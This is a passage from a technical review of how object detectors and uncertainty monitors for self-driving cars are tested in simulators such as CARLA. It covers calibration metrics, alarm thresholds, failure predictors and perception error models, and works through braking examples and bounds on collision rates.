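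Vassilev and colleagues deliberately chose detectors trained on COCO, and they compare this training to the general knowledge people have before driving school. The shared training data also makes the comparison between detectors fairer. But a manufacturer would normally train its detector on road scenes, including some in bad weather, so the distances at which these five failed may not apply to it. A useful follow-up would be to train the same models on driving images and repeat the grid.

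The study also covers only one class of object. Every scenario contains a stop sign, so the researchers can't check their claim that a threshold of 0.75 reduces false alarms. As printed, the algorithm uses each detector's stop-sign score for the image but doesn't check where the box is. If a detector mistook part of the ambulance for a stop sign, that score could count as a success.

The researchers chose both thresholds, 0.20 and 0.75, by hand for this manoeuvre. In experiment 156, the mean was about 0.70 at 25.55 metres, so the detectors did not enter the quadrant with the threshold at 0.75. A threshold of 0.70 would have put them on its edge, but they would still have failed later because the score became unstable. A tester who has saved all the scores can recalculate the results for several thresholds without rerunning the simulator.

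Someone still has to decide which threshold is acceptable. NIST's *Measurement Science for Automated Vehicles*, which describes a newer project with CARLA and a research vehicle, leaves that decision to regulators and industry. The project focuses on driving decisions and doesn't replace a test of the detectors, because its simulator gives the driving system the state of the scene directly.

Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems, including the single object class, the small number of road runs, a stopping formula that ignores complex vehicle dynamics, and CARLA's simplified weather and lack of motion blur. They also regret testing every combination of settings, because the number of scenarios grew so quickly that they could not include more factors or finer steps. For future work, they suggest random sampling or a search that concentrates on the most sensitive conditions.

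They argue that these limits affect the absolute numbers but not the qualitative findings or the method. This is convincing for the method, because another group can substitute its own detectors, stopping distance and thresholds and keep the rest of the procedure. The ranking of weather conditions, which is a qualitative finding, is less certain. CARLA's weather scales have no physical units, so fog may have had a larger effect than rain partly because fog at a setting of 66.67% is more severe than rain at the same setting.

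## Checking whether uncertainty warns of errors

In the stop-sign study, disagreement among the five detectors sometimes fell just as they all stopped detecting the sign. An uncertainty signal therefore needs its own test before a car relies on it. The test should check whether the detector's scores match how often it is right, whether the signal is usually higher for errors than for correct predictions, and whether the signal rises early enough for the car to react. Each needs a separate check because a signal can do well on one and badly on another.

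### Do the scores match the accuracy?

Suppose a detector reports 100 stop signs over a set of CARLA drives, and the tester compares each one with the ground truth. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, count a detection as correct if the class is right and the box overlaps the true box with an IoU above 0.5. The tester applies the same rule to each detection, then sorts the detections into three bins by score.

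| Score | Detections | Average score | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 20 | 0.25 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 30 | 0.50 | 15 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 50 | 0.90 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of detections in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − average score_b|

Here n_b is the number of detections in bin b and N is the total. For this detector, the ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.07.

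With a single bin, the ECE would have been only 0.03, because the average score is 0.65 and the overall accuracy is 0.62. The scores are too low in the bottom bin and too high in the top one, so the two errors partly cancel. Wide bins can hide such errors, while narrow ones may contain too few detections for a reliable accuracy figure. Publishing the table along with the ECE helps because it shows the gap in the top bin, which matters most to a planner that acts only on high scores.

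The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each score p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a correct detection and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

A lower Brier score is better. If every detection in the table had exactly its bin's average score, the Brier score would be 0.21. A detector that gave all 100 detections a score of 0.62 would have an ECE of zero, since 62 of them are correct. Its Brier score would be worse, at 0.24, because it gives correct and incorrect detections the same score.

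Calibrated scores are useful because a developer can derive a threshold from how serious each type of error is. Taylor and colleagues let the user choose λ, the number of false detections worth accepting to avoid one miss. If a box has a probability p of being real, keeping it adds 1 − p false detections on average, while discarding it adds p misses, which are as bad as λp false detections. The car should therefore keep the box if p is at least 1/(1 + λ), which is about 9% for λ = 10. The rule works only if the estimates are accurate. If 20% of the boxes with an estimate just below 9% were real, keeping them would add only four false detections for each miss avoided, but the car would discard them.

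### Does the signal rank errors above correct predictions?

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures how well uncertainty ranks errors above correct predictions. The ROC curve plots the share of errors that trigger an alarm against the share of correct predictions that do, at every possible uncertainty threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct prediction, with ties counting as half. A perfect signal scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5.

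The detector in the table has an AUROC of 0.71 when one minus the score is the signal. The detector that always outputs 0.62 is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so it is useless as a warning. Halving all of the first detector's scores would raise its ECE from 0.07 to about 0.30 but leave its AUROC unchanged, because the detections would stay in the same order.

The rotated-digit experiment by Vogt and colleagues comes close to this second case. Confidence stayed far too high as performance collapsed, but its rank correlation with error was still 0.84, compared with 0.93 for their dropout signal. The confidence scores therefore contained much of the information needed to warn of errors.

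When errors are rare, an uncertainty score can have a high AUROC even though most of its alarms are false. Suppose a threshold flags 90% of wrong frames and 10% of correct ones. If one frame in 1,000 is wrong, the car gets about 110 false alarms for each true one.

A risk-coverage curve is often easier to apply. The tester sorts the predictions from least to most uncertain, keeps the least uncertain share (the coverage), and plots the error rate among those kept (the risk) as that share grows. In the example, the risk is 20% at 50% coverage, 31% at 80% and 38% at 100%. For the detector that always outputs 0.62, the expected risk is 38% at any coverage. A developer who can tolerate a 20% error rate can see from the curve that the car must set aside half its detections. The car must still treat these cautiously, because many of them are real signs.

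### Missed detections have no score

All the calculations so far start from the 100 signs the detector reported. Suppose the drives contained 80 visible signs. The detector found 62 of them and missed 18, but the misses don't affect any of the figures above.

Suppose the same drives are repeated in fog. The detector reports only 50 signs, each with a score of 0.90, and 45 are correct. It misses 35 signs, up from 18, yet the ECE falls from 0.07 to zero, the error rate from 38% to 10%, and the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.09.

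One remedy is to include each missed sign as a prediction with a score of zero, which adds a squared error of 1. The Brier score then rises from 0.33 in clear weather to 0.46 in fog. Reporting the share of missed objects separately is also useful, because a combined score doesn't show which kind of error increased.

Mahin and colleagues' results on real images show the same pattern. They trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes from BDD100K and tested them on images of fog, rain, snow and darkness from another dataset, ACDC. At night, YOLO11m's ECE improved from 0.021 to 0.014, but its mean average precision, a standard measure that reflects both missed objects and false detections, fell by 54%. The detector found 55% of the people in the clear images but only 36% of those in the night images.

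Mahin and colleagues interpret the low ECE of the three YOLO models as consistent agreement between confidence and correctness. This is true of the boxes the models output, but it doesn't show that the models were safe to use at night. The other two detectors were poorly calibrated even in clear weather. Faster R-CNN's ECE rose from 0.20 to 0.28 in rain, and DETR's rose from 0.44 to 0.58 at night.

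A very low ECE can also result from counting boxes that no planner would use. If the detector in the example also output 900 boxes with a score of 0.01, of which nine were correct, its ECE would fall from 0.07 to about 0.007, even though its other detections would be unchanged. The tester should therefore apply the car's own score threshold before measuring calibration. Kuzucu and colleagues recommended this in 2024, according to Taylor and colleagues.

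Ranking measures can also account for misses if the tester evaluates whole frames. For example, a frame could count as an error if the detector missed any visible pedestrian within 30 metres. CARLA's ground truth identifies these frames, and the tester can then calculate how well a frame-level signal separates them from the rest.

### Controlled weather and unfamiliar objects

Mahin and colleagues' clear and bad-weather images came from different datasets, so the cameras and streets changed along with the weather. Simulated data give more control. *MUAD* (Franchi, Yu and colleagues, 2022) provides 10,413 synthetic street images made with a renderer other than CARLA. The training images contain only normal weather and leave out nine kinds of object, including bicycles, cows and food stands. Separate test sets add bad weather (medium or severe fog, rain or snow), the unfamiliar objects, or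 both.

The table compares three signals on SegFormer-B0, the newer of the two segmentation networks tested. The ECE columns come from images without unfamiliar objects. The AUROC columns measure how well each signal separates the pixels of unfamiliar objects from the rest, which is a different task from finding errors.

| Signal | ECE, normal weather | ECE, medium | ECE, severe | AUROC, normal weather | AUROC, severe |
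|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.014 | 0.100 | 0.240 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.012 | 0.076 | 0.159 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.012 | 0.084 | 0.317 | 0.88 | 0.59 |

The methods perform similarly in normal weather. In severe weather, the ensemble is the worst calibrated and the worst at detecting unfamiliar objects, even though its segmentation is the most accurate of the three. Dropout also did best in severe weather on the second network, DeepLab v3+. A developer who chose a method from the normal-weather results could easily pick the wrong one for severe weather.

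Franchi and colleagues designed the dataset assuming that bad weather produces aleatoric uncertainty and new objects produce epistemic uncertainty. However, the training data contained no bad weather, so the weather was unfamiliar to the networks too. They also set the severity levels by eye. Every test set mixes day and night images, so the published averages don't isolate the effect of darkness.

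Taylor and colleagues report that Kuzucu and colleagues recalibrated detectors' confidence scores on Foggy Cityscapes, a set of real street photographs with computer-generated fog. This reduced the error from 18.5 to 10.0 on a measure that also considers box position. The boxes were still less accurate in fog, because recalibration changes only the scores.

*FogDrive* (2026), a newer CARLA dataset, allows a more direct test. It contains about 660 scenes and 133,000 frames, and pairs clear scenes with versions at three fog densities. Its camera fog follows Koschmieder's law, under which contrast at distance d is multiplied by exp(−βd). Visibility in metres is roughly 3/β, whereas CARLA's own fog scale has no such physical meaning. A tester could calibrate a detector on the clear versions, then measure its ECE and missed objects at each fog density. The tester could also compare the paired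 versions to identify objects that the detector found in clear weather but missed in fog.

### Setting an alarm threshold

An uncertainty signal triggers a warning when it exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, testers usually record the signal on normal drives that the model did not train on, split the recording into short windows, and take the highest value in each. They then choose a threshold that few of these values exceed. With one-second windows, a threshold at the 99th percentile gives a false alarm about every 100 seconds of normal driving. The 99.9th percentile gives one about every 17 minutes, and the 99.999th gives one about every 28 hours.

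A tester can't estimate the strictest of these thresholds directly from a short recording. With 1,000 windows, the 99.999th percentile lies beyond the data, so any estimate of it depends on the curve the tester fits to the data. CARLA can supply more normal driving, but by the rule of three, showing that false alarms occur less than once an hour takes about three hours of driving without a false alarm.

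The tester then fixes the threshold and runs the system on separate scenarios that contain failures. Three measures matter here:

- the detection rate, which is the share of failures preceded by an alarm
- the false-alarm rate, preferably per minute or hour of driving
- the lead time from the first alarm to the failure

Counting false alarms by frame can be misleading because one false alarm may last for many frames. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead treat a run of consecutive alarm frames as one event. The event counts as a false alarm if no collision risk occurs during it or in the next three seconds.

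The lead time a car needs depends on its speed and the road. At 30 mph, a car covers the dry-road stopping distance from the stop-sign study in 1.9 seconds, so it needs an alarm at least that long before it would reach a stationary obstacle. On the study's wet road, it needs 3.8 seconds. A later alarm may still reduce the impact speed.

An average lead time should include the failures the monitor missed, each with a lead time of zero. Otherwise, a monitor that catches only the easiest failures can appear to give the earliest warnings.

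### An early test in the Udacity simulator

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) tested this approach in the Udacity simulator, which is simpler than CARLA. The test used DAVE-2, a small network that steers a car along a track directly from camera images and doesn't classify objects. The uncertainty signal was the variation in the predicted steering angle, measured with either Monte Carlo dropout or a deep ensemble.

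The researchers trained the networks in sunny weather. The test contained 265 failures, mostly the car leaving the road. The failures came from drives in extreme weather or darkness, drives in milder rain, fog and snow, and sunny drives with deliberately faulty networks. The researchers fitted a gamma distribution to the signal from sunny drives and tried alarm thresholds from its 95th to its 99.999th percentile. They checked for alarms one, two and three seconds before each failure.

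The table gives averages over the three groups of failures. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct. SelfOracle measures how poorly a separate network reconstructs the camera image, and ThirdEye uses maps of the parts of the image the driving network relies on.

| Method | Precision | Failures caught 1 s before | 2 s before | 3 s before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 passes | 37% | 98% | 95% | 83% |
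| Ensemble of 5 | 78% | 100% | 97% | 84% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 96% | 100% | 99% | 84% |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 94% | 79% | 64% |
| ThirdEye | 24% | 93% | 89% | 82% |

The ensembles clearly did best. An ensemble of five took just 2.5 milliseconds per image, though DAVE-2 is far smaller than a modern detector. The abstract's claim that ensembles caught most failures without any false alarms holds for the ensemble of 50 in most of the tests, but not for the ensemble of five in extreme weather, where more than half of the alarms were false (42% precision).

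The design also makes the task easier than it would be on a road. Grewal and colleagues counted false alarms only on sunny drives with a fault-free network. An alarm that went off whenever it snowed would catch every failure in snow, and the study would not count its false alarms on snowy stretches that the car handled well. On the sunny drives with faulty networks, which partly address this problem, the ensemble of five still caught 81% of failures three seconds ahead. But a faulty network could also produce high uncertainty for a whole lap. A stricter test would count false alarms on successful drives with the same weather and network as the failures.

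The researchers also chose each method's best threshold using the test results, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic. They had only one sunny simulation per group of failures to set thresholds, which is little data for estimating a 99.9th percentile.

### Later tests in CARLA

Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, ran a closer equivalent in CARLA, using the Bench2Drive routes and three end-to-end driving models (DriveTransformer, UniAD and VAD). Their monitor is a small model whose inputs are the driving model's internal representations of other road users, the car's own motion and the map. It learns from recorded failures which patterns tend to come before a collision, a traffic-rule violation or a departure from the route. It is therefore a trained failure predictor rather than an uncertainty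 signal in the usual sense, and it needs examples of failures, whereas a threshold set on normal driving does not.

They trained it on 132 routes, tuned it on 44 and tested it on another 44. An alarm counted if it came in the two seconds before the failure. The threshold allowed false alarms on at most 5% of frames, or about three seconds per minute of safe driving.

On DriveTransformer, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.72 for a simpler signal based on how much the car's plans and controls had recently changed. Yet the monitor caught 49.7% of the failures and the simpler signal caught 50.5%. The monitor's higher AUROC mostly reflected alarms on more of the frames before each failure, which doesn't increase the number of failures caught. Its average lead time was only slightly longer, at 0.70 seconds compared with 0.63, with missed failures counted as zero. For the failures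 it caught, the monitor's lead time averaged about 1.4 seconds, less than the 1.9 seconds a car needs to stop from 30 mph.

The detection rates also need a comparison with chance. CARLA ran at 20 steps per second, so each two-second window contained 40 steps. A monitor that raised alarms at random on 5% of steps, independently, would catch about 87% of failures (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). Real alarms tend to come in runs, which lowers the chance level but leaves it well above zero. One of the comparison methods had an AUROC of 0.52 on UniAD, barely better than guessing, and still caught 49% of the failures. Testers can estimate the chance level by matching the alarms from one drive with the failure times from another.

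Liang and colleagues chose the 5% threshold on the same routes they used for testing, but they also repeated the test with thresholds fixed in advance. On 220 new Bench2Drive routes, the monitor caught 69–72% of the failures, with false alarms on 2.7–6.4% of frames. On 20 routes from another CARLA benchmark, it caught 50–68%. The thresholds therefore worked reasonably well on new simulated routes. However, the detection rate for DriveTransformer was much higher on the new Bench2Drive routes than on the original ones, so the rate depends heavily on which failures the routes contain.

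In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) set out to control the share of missed dangers directly. They drew the car's planned path on the camera image and asked a vision-language model whether it was safe. A path counted as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds led to a collision in CARLA. The test used 15,321 frames from three kinds of Fail2Drive scenario, and 2,489 of the paths were unsafe.

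Without calibration, the model Qwen flagged 4.6% of the unsafe paths and the model Cosmos flagged 39.1%. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal features and used conformal prediction to set separate thresholds for safe and unsafe paths, aiming to catch 90% of the unsafe ones. Detection rates rose to 89.6% for Qwen and 88.4% for Cosmos. False alarms also rose, from 0.3% to 51.8% of safe paths for Qwen and from 1.9% to 44.5% for Cosmos. With these proportions of safe and unsafe paths, about three-quarters of the alarms were false.

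The conformal method met its target, which concerns only the unsafe paths. It can always reach a high detection rate by raising more alarms. The result's usefulness depends on how well the underlying signal separates safe from unsafe paths, and here the separation was weak.

### Uncertainty about a plan and the risk of a crash

Some recent driving models score thousands of possible paths, and the spread of those scores can also serve as an uncertainty signal. In *Centaur*, Sima, Chitta and colleagues (2025) tested such a signal on NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark built from recordings of real driving. They sorted 100 candidate paths into five directions, from sharp left to sharp right, added up the scores in each group and calculated the entropy of the five totals. They counted a plan as a failure if its benchmark score was zero, which can happen when it causes a collision or leaves the drivable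 area.

The alarm threshold was half the maximum entropy. At that setting, the signal caught 62.8% of the failures and classified 73.6% of all frames correctly. Accuracy is a poor measure here because only 15.6% of the frames were failures, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would have been right 84.4% of the time. By calculation from these figures, the signal raised a false alarm on about 24% of the successful frames, and about two in three alarms were false.

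The 15.6% failure rate is hard to reconcile with the planner's average benchmark score of 90.3 out of 100, because the average could be at most 84.4 if that share of all frames scored zero. The two figures must come from different frames or scoring rules, so the false-alarm estimates are approximate. Sima and colleagues also report only one threshold per signal and no lead times. Clustering the paths helped a little. Without it, entropy over the 100 separate paths caught 61.7% of the failures, with false alarms on about 28% of the successful frames.

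Xiong and colleagues found that general uncertainty signals did much worse at predicting collisions than their own monitor, which learns from past collisions and compares the planned path with the predicted paths of other road users. They tested UniAD on nuScenes, a set of real recordings, and counted a plan as a collision if it came within one metre of another road user. Monte Carlo dropout, measured by how much the end of the planned path varied, had an AUROC of 0.64, while their monitor reached 0.90. In NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator that re-renders real scenes, dropout scored 0.50, no better than guessing, and their monitor scored 0.87.

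The difference from the Udacity results makes sense. In a lane-keeping test, uncertainty about the steering angle is closely related to the failure, which is steering off the road. In traffic, variation in the plan doesn't measure whether anything is in the way. A planner may be unsure which of two empty lanes to take, although both are safe, or be quite certain about a path that crosses the path of an undetected cyclist.

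Across four driving models on nuScenes, even the better monitor caught only 34–54% of the collision episodes when the threshold allowed one false alarm every two minutes. It caught 71–84% when the threshold allowed one every 30 seconds. The test data contained only about 50 minutes of driving, too little to measure the much lower false-alarm rates that a car in regular use would need.

Between 11% and 21% of the collisions involved an object that the driving model had not detected. A simpler version of the monitor, which uses only the driving model's internal features, caught a smaller share of these collisions than of the others when the threshold allowed false alarms on 10% of safe frames. With UniAD, both versions caught few of the collisions with undetected objects.

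## Working out how missed detections affect braking

Suppose a car drives towards a pedestrian at 50 km/h, and two detectors each report the pedestrian in 90% of frames over the last 100 metres. Detector A misses the pedestrian only between 100 and 90 metres, which does no harm because the car still has more than four seconds before it must brake. Detector B misses the pedestrian only between 30 and 20 metres. If the planner brakes only when it has to, uses only the current frame and takes one second to react, the car starts braking about 6 metres from the pedestrian and hits them at about 37 km/h, even on a dry road.

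To estimate a collision rate from a detection rate, a tester needs to know where missed detections occur, how long they last and how the car brakes.

### Which misses change the braking

Most detection errors don't affect braking. Pham Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, ran the detector YOLOv8s on real images from nuScenes at two resolutions and passed the results to a simple braking controller. Doubling the resolution changed the controller's loss, a penalty for braking too little or too much, on only 273 of 3,376 frames. Across several datasets and controllers, 34–62% of the upgrades that affected the loss increased it. In one frame, the detector found a bus at the higher resolution that it had missed at the lower one. The bus was outside the car's path, but the system misjudged its position and braked hard.

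*Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) identifies missed detections that would affect the car's control by adding a hypothetical object at one location after another and checking whether the controller's command changes. The controller considers objects up to 80 metres ahead in a corridor 2.4 metres wide, and calculates the deceleration needed to stop before each one. For a stationary object at distance d, this is v²/(2d), where v is the car's speed. The controller slows the car if the required deceleration is at least 1 m/s² and brakes hard from 3.5 m/s².

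A car travelling at 50 km/h needs to brake at just under 1 m/s² to stop for a stationary pedestrian 100 metres away, so missing the pedestrian changes nothing. At 20 metres, it needs to brake at nearly 5 m/s², and a miss makes it keep its speed when it should brake hard. The distance at which hard braking starts depends on speed, and is about 28 metres at 50 km/h but only 10 metres at 30 km/h. The effect of a miss also depends on the rest of the scene, because a car already braking hard for a lorry would still do so if it missed a cyclist behind the lorry.

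The experiments ran in closed loop in CARLA on 155 Bench2Drive routes that require braking, with three seeds per route. They compared three image sizes with a method that starts with the smallest and re-examines only the areas that could change the braking.

| Detector input | Missed braking episodes per run | Unnecessary hard braking per run | Runs with a preventable collision |
|---|---|---|---|
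| 320 pixels | 0.44 | 4.25 | 1.5% |
| 512 pixels | 0.35 | 3.90 | 1.7% |
| 960 pixels | 0.33 | 3.97 | 1.1% |
| 320 pixels, with selected areas at the 960-pixel scale | 0.28 | 3.07 | 0.4% |

Raising the detector's resolution from 320 to 512 pixels cut missed braking episodes by a fifth, but collisions did not fall. The four versions collided in about 7, 8, 5 and 2 of 465 runs, and these counts are too small to rank the first three with much confidence. The selective method's lead was statistically significant only over the 512-pixel detector. All four versions also braked hard unnecessarily three or four times per run, which a test that counts only misses would not detect.

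A self-driving car can hit an object it has detected. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) found that the driving model DiffusionDrive had detected the other road user in 95.9% of its collisions in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that re-renders real scenes. However, the study counted a road user as detected if the model found it in at least half the frames in which it was between 5 and 35 metres away. A car could count as detected even if the model missed it for the second in which braking should have begun, so some of these collisions may involve such misses.

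*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) describes driving models, built on vision-language models, that perceive an obstacle but don't brake for it. In CARLA scenes with an obstacle in the road, the planned path ran into it in 58% of cases at familiar sites and 65% at new ones.

### Replacing the detector with a model of its errors

A perception error model is a program that takes the simulator's true list of objects, removes some, shifts others, and passes the altered list to the planner. It replaces both the sensors and the detector, so the simulator doesn't have to produce realistic camera images, which saves a lot of computation. The tester can also change one kind of error while keeping the others fixed.

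In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) used such models with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, in the LGSVL simulator (later called SVL). In one set of tests, Apollo followed another vehicle to a red light while the error model removed that vehicle from the list for varying periods. The model was a two-state Markov chain, in which the vehicle is either detected or missed in each frame and the chance of switching depends only on the current state. This lets the tester set the overall detection rate and the average length of a gap in detection separately.

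The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate up to about 75%, then levelled off. The length of the gaps in detection mattered much more. Apollo could avoid a collision at a low detection rate as long as each gap was short.

Errors in position had little effect in the pedestrian tests. With a pedestrian standing in the road, Apollo failed even when it received the true position, so its planner was at fault. Losing track of a jaywalking pedestrian was far more serious. The error model reported the pedestrian in every frame, so a standard detection rate would have been 100%, but it sometimes treated them as a new object, which prevented Apollo from estimating their speed. As the chance of this approached one half per frame, Apollo stopped predicting that the pedestrian would enter its path and did not brake.

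The researchers had chosen these errors by hand. In a later study, *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) learned them from data. They ran Apollo's perception software on the real recordings in nuScenes and compared its output with the human labels. They divided the area around the car into zones, using rings 10 metres wide and 30-degree sectors, and split each zone by how much of the object was visible. Each combination of zone and visibility had its own Markov chain for misses and its own distribution of position errors. Where data were scarce, the model drew on neighbouring zones.

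The researchers built one model for a front camera, one for LiDAR, and one for camera, LiDAR and radar together. They used each model in 500 runs of three scenarios in the SVL simulator, with Apollo driving the car. They counted a distance under 1 metre as a collision.

| Scenario | Camera only | LiDAR only | All sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses the road | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Slower vehicle ahead | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
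| Both together | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

With 500 runs, a result of 0% is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. In the first scenario, the camera detected the pedestrian about as often as the other setups did, but it failed because it placed them so inaccurately that Apollo did not recognize the danger. The study counted a detection as correct if it was within 10 metres of the true position, so a pedestrian in the road could be reported on the pavement and still count as detected. Collisions were less frequent in the third scenario than in the first because two obstacles made Apollo drive more slowly.

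These models contain only the errors their developers put in. The 2023 version never adds an object that isn't there, so it can't produce phantom braking. It can reproduce fog only if the recordings contain fog. In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025) argue that simple error models miss some of the ways detectors fail, and train a generative model to imitate a detector more closely.

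The best test of an error model is whether the car behaves the same way with it as with the real perception system. This requires track tests if the model was learned from real recordings. If it was learned in CARLA, the tester can run the actual detector in the same scenarios and compare the results.

Error models also help with rare collisions. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, learned one from a detector trained on real KITTI images and used it in CARLA, where a car had to brake for a vehicle that stopped abruptly. Their method makes harmful errors more frequent in the simulation and then corrects for this by giving each run a weight:

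weight = probability of the run's errors under the original model / their probability under the altered model

Suppose a collision requires ten missed detections in a row, and the original model misses 10% of frames independently. Simulating the original model directly would take billions of runs to produce one collision. If the altered model misses 50% of frames, ten misses in a row occur about once in 1,000 runs, and each such run gets a weight of (0.1/0.5)¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Multiplying that frequency by the weight gives the original probability of one in ten billion. The estimate is only as accurate as the original model, and it depends heavily on the assumption that misses are independent.

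### Calculating a bound on the collision rate

Running an error model many times gives an estimate of the collision rate. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, instead calculated a lower and an upper bound on that rate. In their CARLA test, a car approached a stationary red Toyota Prius and had to stop before coming within 5 metres of it. A version of the YOLO11 network reported in each frame whether the Prius was there.

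The braking controller uses two quantities. One is the time until a collision at the current speed. The other is how the distance to the Prius compares with the braking distance, allowing two seconds for a human driver to react. If only one crosses its threshold, the car brakes lightly, and if both do, it brakes fully. The controller has no memory, so whenever the network misses the Prius, the car releases the brakes.

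#### Measuring detection by distance

The researchers first drove the car towards the Prius 500 times at a constant 6 m/s, starting about 210 metres away. This gave 181,000 data points, each consisting of a distance and a hit or a miss. They sorted the points into distance bins and calculated the share of hits in each.

These shares are estimates, so the second step puts a binomial confidence interval around each. For 95% confidence that all the intervals are right at once, the 5% risk of error is divided among them. With 40 bins, each interval therefore needs 99.875% confidence.

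The third step accounts for variation within a bin. A detector that finds the Prius in half the frames between 30 and 40 metres probably finds it more often at 30 metres than at 40. The researchers fit a smooth logistic curve to all the data, calculate how much the curve changes across the bin, and widen the interval by that amount at both ends.

A curve from the same paper shows how large this effect can be. In a separate test with an artificial detector, the researchers set the detection probability at distance x to

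p(x) = 1 / [1 + exp(0.1(x − 35))]

The probability of detection falls from 0.62 at 30 metres to 0.38 at 40. With 2,000 frames in that bin and half of them hits, the confidence interval would be about 0.46 to 0.54, which excludes the true values at both ends. Widening it by 0.24 on each side gives about 0.22 to 0.78, which easily includes both. Splitting the bin in two would halve the widening, but each half would have fewer frames and so a wider confidence interval.

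#### Combining detection with braking

The next step combines these intervals with a model of the car's motion. The model divides the possible distances and speeds into a grid, with each cell covering a small range of both. At each time step, the car moves to a new cell, which depends on whether the network detected the Prius and therefore whether the car braked. Some cells represent a safe stop and others a collision.

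The board is an interval Markov decision process, a model that allows for two kinds of uncertainty. The detection probability is known only as a range, such as 0.22 to 0.78. The next square can also be uncertain even when the network's output is known, because a square covers several speeds and the faster ones take the car further. The model allows every square the car could reach, without assigning them probabilities. If every move had a known probability, the board would be a Markov chain, and a program could calculate the exact chance of a collision. Instead, a program named PRISM searches the permitted values and moves for the combinations that give the lowest and highest chance.

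In a much smaller example, a car will stop in time if it makes a detection in any of its three remaining frames. If the detection probability in each frame is between 0.5 and 0.7, the collision rate is the chance of missing all three, which is between 0.3³ (2.7%) and 0.5³ (12.5%).

#### Comparing the bounds with 500 braking runs

To check the calculation, the researchers ran the complete system 500 times from 50 metres at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The car crashed in 330 runs, or 66%, with a 95% interval of 62% to 70%. They compared this crash rate with the bounds from four methods, calculated with a range of bin widths.

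| Method | Did its bounds contain the observed rate? |
|---|---|
| Confidence intervals, widened for variation within the bin | Yes, at every bin width |
| Confidence intervals without the widening | Only with small bins |
| Plain hit rates, as in earlier work | Never |
| Confidence intervals of the logistic curve alone | Not with small bins |

The third row shows that multiplying measured detection rates together can predict collisions poorly, and the fourth shows that using a fitted curve can too. The fitted curve was almost exactly right in the test with the artificial detector because that detector followed a logistic curve, but YOLO11 did not follow one closely enough.

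The bounds contained the observed rate at every bin width, but that is only useful if they are reasonably narrow, since bounds of 0% and 100% would also have contained it. Cleaveland and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds were quite wide for large bins in the artificial test. In that test, 70% of the full widening would still have been enough. The CARLA comparison also used only one obstacle, one starting distance and one starting speed. A stronger check would repeat it at several speeds, including some at which crashes are rare, because a developer is more likely to need a bound near 1% than one near 66%.

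### When one cause hides the object in every frame

The calculation assumes that the chance of a detection depends only on the car's current state, so a miss in one frame doesn't affect the chance of a miss in another frame at the same distance. Real misses tend to persist from frame to frame, for instance when a pedestrian's dark coat blends into the background.

The table shows how much this matters for a detector that misses 10% of frames. The two middle rows use a Markov chain like the one in the Apollo tests.

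| How misses occur | Chance of missing ten given frames in a row |
|---|---|
| Independently | 1 in 10 billion |
| In gaps of 2 frames on average | 1 in 5,120 |
| In gaps of 10 frames on average | 3.9% |
| One cause hides the object throughout, in 10% of drives | 10% |

The detection rate is 90% in every row. At 20 frames per second, ten frames last half a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres.

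A tracker can bridge short gaps in detection but not long ones. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car ahead after 9 missed frames in a row, and 5 more misses lead to a crash. If misses are independent and occur in 10% of frames, the chance of 14 in a row is one in 100 trillion, but it rises to 2.5% if gaps average 10 frames. A safety case that assumed independent misses would badly underestimate the risk of a crash if the detector's misses came in gaps that long.

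In *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, Motro and Ghosh (2019) found that assuming independent misses can also make the tracker itself wrong about whether an object exists. In a KITTI recording, a LiDAR detector lost a car for three time steps, probably because the car was far away and its black surfaces absorbed the laser light. A tracker that assumed independent misses at a rate of 5% would have cut the probability that the car existed from 99.9% to 11%. One that allowed for persistent misses would have kept it at 87.5%. They therefore had the tracker also model whether each object is currently detectable, a state that can last from one frame to the next. This improved tracking with all three detectors they tried.

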